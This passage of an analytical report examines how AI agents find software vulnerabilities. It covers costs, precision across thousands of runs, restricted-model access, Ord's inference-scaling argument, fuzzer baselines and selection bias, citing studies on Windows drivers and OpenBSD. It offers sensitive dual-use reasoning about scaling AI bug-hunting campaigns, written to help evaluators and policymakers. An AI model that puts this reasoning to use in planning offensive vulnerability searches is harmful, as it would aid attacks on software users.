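Some commercial systems nevertheless deliver reports that are mostly correct. Lbath and colleagues report that companies on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne judged 72 percent of 886 closed reports from the XBOW agent genuine. At half an hour per report, that is about 42 minutes of reading for each genuine one. A security firm confirmed 96 percent of the findings of another agent, Aikido Attack. By contrast, the curl project confirmed only about 5 percent of the reports it received in 2025, which would mean ten hours of reading for each genuine report.

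None of these figures shows what happens when a user makes a thousand runs. In the Windows search, Grok's precision fell from 100 percent of reports in the first million tokens to 50 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third. Without a crash detector, a user would have to stop when reading another batch of reports took more effort than the next bug was worth. The fourth premise therefore limits the size of a campaign to find these flaws but does not rule one out.

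### Money, skill and access

The cost is modest for a company. Sol's twelve day-long runs cost $4,318, and Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The skill required is harder to quantify. Anthropic used a simple scaffold around an existing coding agent, while Kim and colleagues wrote 31,200 lines of Python for their test. Much of that code ran virtual machines and graded reports, so someone searching for bugs without comparing models would need less.

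Access is a bigger obstacle than money for some users. Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected partners, and public versions of some models refuse some security requests. If a developer tests a restricted model with its safeguards off, the score may understate what a partner can extract and overstate what anyone else can. The fifth premise therefore has to specify both the model and the user.

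For people outside the partner programs, the relevant score is that of the best model they can use. Lbath and colleagues estimate that generally available systems matched expert precision in unassisted bug finding about nine months after the first system did, and that open-weight models took about 14 months. The estimates are based on the first documented use on real software, so the models may have reached that precision earlier.

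Falling prices also let more users afford large searches. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of general benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year. The estimate is unstable, since other ways of averaging his data give factors from 27 to 32,000, but even at the lowest rate, a $20,000 search would cost less than $1,000 within a year.

### Ord on buying capability after training

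In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines what follows if money spent on running a model can replace money spent on training it. The paper mainly concerns laws that use training compute to identify potentially dangerous models. The EU AI Act applies extra duties above 10^25 training operations, and a California law uses 10^26. Forethought published an earlier version of the argument as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

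Such laws assume that training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Ord argues that a user can weaken this connection by using more compute when running the model. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more compute per task and performs like a model trained with 10^27. Few people could afford this for every task, but someone could apply an even larger factor, such as 100,000, to a few important ones. Users with more money would then get more capability from the same model.

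Vulnerability discovery fits the description well because it takes many steps, a tool can often verify the result, and one success can justify a large expense. But Ord does not analyze bug finding, and he accepts that performance often reaches a plateau that more compute cannot overcome. He would keep training thresholds and add capability tests that assume a large budget at the time of use.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument against published scores. He found that using a tenth of the training compute required about 25 times as much compute at the time of use. In his main example, the less heavily trained models needed 1.6 million tokens to match what the others did with 111,300, a factor of about 14. Ord's example implies a factor of about 20, so the two roughly agree on the tradeoff. Unlike Ord, Ruiloba Portilla doubts that it holds over a thousandfold difference in training, because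 scores in his data level off and because a larger model often gained more from each extra token on the harder benchmarks.

The rate of 1.4 comes from models answering general questions at greater length, and nobody has measured it for repeated searches with a crash detector. If it did apply to repeated runs, a thousand-run campaign would improve results as much as multiplying training compute by well over a hundred. Ord's argument gives evaluators a good reason to test with large budgets, but they can't use it to predict how much higher the results will be.

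### One bug, any bug and the gap between models

The evidence that standard scores understate what a well-resourced user can extract is strongest for the chance of finding or reproducing a given bug on a benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on CyberGym more than doubled with 30 trials and no spending limit. Real software rarely comes with a list of its bugs, but the 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft later fixed provide a partial one. Kim and colleagues matched Sol's reports to 37 of them (16 percent) and the combined reports of all seven models to 58 (25 percent). They do not report how these shares grew during the runs, so the matches do not measure how much a shorter run would have understated what the models can find.

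The chance of finding any bug was much higher. Sol found at least one in each of the twelve targets, even though it missed at least 84 percent of the known bugs. In the second experiment, half of the runs with Ghidra that found anything had produced a confirmed bug by 160,000 output tokens, 8 percent of the budget. A short run may therefore only slightly understate the chance of finding any bug in a target as large as a Windows driver.

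A user who needs a serious bug has fewer to choose from. Of Sol's 116 bugs, 24 might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges, and only four of those still crashed the newer version of Windows. Spread over those four, the whole search cost about $1,080 per bug. As a user's requirements for a "usable" bug get stricter, the search becomes more like a search for one particular bug, and the budget matters more.

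The gap between models can grow or shrink with the budget. Sol had found 2.8 times as many bugs as Grok after a million tokens per run and 4.6 times as many after 3 million, so the shorter test understated Sol's lead. Repeated runs close the gap only on bugs that both models can find, since both eventually succeed.

AISI has good evidence that small budgets understate progress between model generations, but only on its own security tasks. The models tested on Windows come from different developers and are roughly contemporary. Nobody has tested an older and a newer model from the same developer on unknown bugs at several budgets. Comparisons also need a good number of bugs. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of ten cheap models on 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had discovered, cites an earlier test on a few famous bugs in which the models' ranking changed from task to task.

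### A target with no bug left

If a program has no vulnerabilities left, no number of runs will find one, and every vulnerability a model reports will be false. Whatever the model's benchmark score, it overstates what a user can extract from that program.

The example can be made more realistic. Let q be the chance that a target contains a bug within the model's reach, and p the chance that one run finds it if it is there. The chance of success in k runs is then:

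chance of a find = q · (1 − (1 − p)^k)

As the number of runs grows, the chance of finding a bug approaches q, the share of targets with a reachable bug, and never exceeds it. Most benchmark builders chose programs with a known bug, so q is close to 1 and a one-run score estimates p, the chance that a single run finds a bug that is there. If p is the same in the field, a large campaign's success rate exceeds the one-run score only when q is greater than p. That requires a reachable bug in more than one target in 20 when the score is 5 percent, and in more than four in five when it is 80 percent. Higher scores are therefore more likely to overstate a user's chance on a new target, unless the target is large enough to be almost certain to contain a bug.

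Failed runs are also poor evidence that a program is clean. Suppose a target has a 50 percent chance of containing a reachable bug, and each run has a 1 percent chance of finding the bug if it exists. After a hundred runs without a find, the chance that the target contains a reachable bug is still 27 percent.

Real programs may not often run short of bugs to find. Lbath and colleagues cite one older study that found no clear decline in the supply of bugs in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Mythos Preview still found a serious flaw in OpenBSD. In the newer records, where they could date the faulty code, Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that old bugs were running out.

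### A generator of random guesses

A generator with no understanding of code could still get a high pass@23,000 score. If the target has 1,000 functions and there are ten kinds of flaw, the generator can choose at random from 10,000 possible reports. If one of those reports is correct, 23,000 guesses have a 90 percent chance of including it.

A generator of random guesses is useless to anyone who has to read them, because checking them all amounts to searching the whole program. But if the generator produces random test inputs and a crash detector checks each one in a fraction of a second, the result is a simple fuzzer, and fuzzers work. OSS-Fuzz has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities, according to Wang and colleagues. The user can extract bugs this way, but success depends mostly on the number of tries and the detector.

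Success after many samples therefore shows what the whole system can do with its budget. It shows the model's own capability only if the model does better than a simple substitute with the same budget and verifier. o3's eight correct reports out of 36 beat random guessing, even allowing for the short input and the hint about the type of flaw. But random guessing is easy to beat, and a good fuzzer would be a fairer comparison.

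An evaluator could give a fuzzer and a model the same target and the same total budget, including the time people spend on checking, and count the distinct bugs each finds. At an assumed four cents per core-hour, the $20,000 spent on OpenBSD would buy 57 years of fuzzing on a single core. That might find many bugs in neglected code, but would probably find fewer in code that has already been fuzzed for years. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzing to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects, so the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that fuzzers had missed is good evidence that Mythos Preview added something beyond fuzzing. For flaws that do not cause a crash, the baseline could be a conventional code scanner, with the same amount of reading time.

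In the Windows study, Kim and colleagues compare the models with one another but not with a fuzzer, although three-quarters of the bugs were in disk-image parsers, a kind of code that researchers have built specialized fuzzers to test. Sol's price of $37 per bug is low, but nobody knows what $4,318 of fuzzing would have found in the same files.

### Credit for operators and the effect of selection

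Sceptics often object, with good evidence, that the people and software around the model deserve the credit. Riegler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks on which the same model solved between 20 and 80 percent, depending on the scaffold. In their own test, a small model's perfect result collapsed when they removed the hand-written parts of the system. They conclude that capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test protocol together.

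This objection weakens claims about what a model can do alone, but not the claim about well-resourced users, who by definition bring their own scaffold and expertise. If operators supply much of the capability, a test with a plain scaffold leaves out what such a user would add. The objection matters more when someone takes an expert team's result as evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the same model.

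Selection is the more damaging objection, because readers compare the published successes with average benchmark results. Kim and colleagues report all 84 runs in their comparison of models, so readers can estimate the size of this effect. Thirty-five runs found nothing. The average over all 84 was 3.0 bugs, but someone who saw only the successful runs would calculate 5.1.
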